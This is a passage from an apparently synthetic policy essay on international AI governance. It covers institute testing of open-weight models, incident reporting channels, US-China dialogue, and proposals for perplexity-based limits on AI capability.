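Losing one institute reduces this chance slightly but does not undo the others' work. Publishing the weights can increase the number of testers, as when Japan's institute examined GLM-5.3 without needing anyone's permission. However, institutes that copy each other's methods will miss the same things.

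Published weights cannot be recalled, so institutes that test a model after release can only warn people and tell defenders what to repair first. Joint testing does the most good when the developer gives institutes access before publication, which still depends on the developer's goodwill or on a law.

Incident reporting is less affected by who owns the model. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria so that governments can compare incidents. A model's host can file a report from its own records. If an attacker used a private copy, the victim has to file the report and may not know which model was involved. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first.

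During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments expected the next exchange in November.

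Graylin and colleagues heard more detailed ideas in Shanghai. One was a shared list of incident types, with a standard report form and agreed levels of urgency. The proposed precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules and signals to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres. The agreement did not require either side to trust the other or reduce its fleet. Several people also supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

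According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese regulators mostly understand AI safety as information control, and Chinese laboratories treat it as compliance with rules. Proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to get far in China, while joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons has better prospects. These impressions come from conversations at one conference, but they match China's October draft, which covered hacking tools in detail.

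After a summit in May, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that the United States and China could agree on best practices for evaluating models. The law firm Baker McKenzie finds it hard to imagine substantive coordination, partly because American intelligence agencies regard China as a persistent cyber threat. Sharing detailed evaluations of models' hacking ability would reveal something about each side's weapons. An incident channel requires less disclosure, which is probably why it came first.

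### What capability limits would need

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose going beyond testing. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

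They suggest perplexity as a measure. After the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer can give the model new text and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p over all the tokens is the loss, L, and

perplexity = e^L

If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that laboratories agree not to go below.

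OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures the week before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, so the proposal has some substance. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

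Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures. But loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He warns that a limit based on loss would be easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

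Evidence from open-weight models supports the first of these concerns. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A perplexity limit could therefore slow progress by about half at most, if closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain.

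This is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A host that reaches the limit can stop improving its model, but anyone can continue training a published one. If a single model could improve by 6.9 points a year after publication, a developer that wanted it to stay below a danger level for two years would have to publish it about 14 points below that level. That gap is roughly a year of progress at the open frontier. Most people with a private copy would achieve less, because Ivanov's trend reflects the work of well-funded laboratories. An agreement would still need a stricter limit for publication than for hosting.

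Openness also helps here, because anyone can measure a published model's perplexity on text that its developer has never seen. Outsiders need special access to do the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's hosted models. But the check requires the base model, from before reinforcement learning, and developers often publish only the finished version. An agreement could require them to give the base model to a testing institute before publication.

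The largest gap is in membership. The voluntary AI safety accord concluded at the White House in September involved American firms such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If only these companies observed a limit, Chinese open models could soon reach it. In early December, Raschka put the best of them 93 days behind, measured on a general index rather than by perplexity. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that each laboratory might prefer a general slowdown but fears slowing down alone.

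Open-weight developers might not exceed the limit. danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that they lack the computing power to lead, and that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself inside the leading laboratories. On this view, governments could stop frontier development and leave open weights alone. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument is plausible for the first few months of a pause, particularly since Chinese laboratories learn from the outputs of American models and would have less to copy. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which do not require a self-improving model.

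*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for American legislation to slow frontier AI development, safety coordination with China, and continued controls on chips. Many Chinese laboratories dislike that combination. Some of the people Graylin and colleagues met argued that a shortage of computing power makes laboratories spend less on safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, but a limit that leaves American companies with more chips will look to Beijing like a way to preserve those companies' lead.

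Foreign customers may have more influence than either government expects. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and depend increasingly on foreign revenue. If enough governments and companies refused to buy from a developer whose models had not been tested, it would lose revenue it could not easily replace. Stanford FSI describes a possible "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese systems, in which middle powers would agree on common standards and pool their purchasing. It warns that such coalitions are hard to organise and that Washington might try to break one up with bilateral deals. A coalition's purchasing power would also give it no influence over a developer that gave its weights away and sold nothing.

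For capability limits to work, dependent states would have to refuse to fund or host training runs that exceed the limit, and require tests of the models they buy. In return, they would probably want continued releases below the limit and access to hosted models above it. Stanford FSI sees room for a similar bargain, with the United States offering reliable access to frontier models in exchange for safety commitments. But few countries trust American promises, many have nothing to bargain with, and warnings about catastrophes do not persuade governments that are more worried about jobs.

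Better open models could make it easier for states to agree on limits. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because the most capable ones are now Chinese. A safe American model would give governments a good reason to accept limits, since their hospitals and ministries would not depend on the models those limits ruled out, though it would not prevent anyone from publishing a dangerous model.

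### Would wider ownership make agreements fairer?

Many people outside the United States and China would object that this discussion treats their countries as a problem for others to manage. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, presents openness as a way to give people more say over AI. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, calls it a path to long-term independence. If only two countries own the leading models, they will write the rules to suit themselves, and everyone else will have good reason to evade them. A state with its own model can test claims about danger for itself, refuse an unfair offer and accept a limit as an equal. It may then take more care to keep the agreement, because it helped make it and would lose something if it collapsed.

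OpenAI's proposal says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it offers no procedure for countries such as Kenya or Indonesia to take part in that decision. It also says that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems for their own security. If only the richest laboratories could afford the safeguards required to go beyond a set limit, countries without such laboratories would find it harder to build those systems.

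The main counterargument is that having more capable developers makes a dangerous release more likely. In the probability model, if their number doubles from six to twelve, each one's chance of publishing must fall from 10% to 5.1% to keep the overall risk the same. Fairness would therefore have to change developers' behavior a lot. It might, since a government that helped set a limit could enforce it on its own companies, but nobody has measured the effect.

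The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives only limited support to the idea of an unequal agreement on AI models. The treaty is openly unequal. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to do without them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. It has lasted for more than half a century with nearly universal membership, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. An unequal agreement can therefore last if it offers most states something useful, but it may still fail to bind the states that most want what it forbids. The treaty also relied on control of uranium and plutonium, and there is no equivalent for model weights that anyone can copy.

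States can share ownership of models below the danger level, and of the institutions that set that level, without each having a frontier model. Even *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", and most national models are of this kind. Guterres' fund could pay for the computing power, and more countries could join the testing network, which originally included only one African country and none from Latin America. A government whose own experts had found the dangerous ability in a model could more easily explain at home why it had agreed not to publish it.
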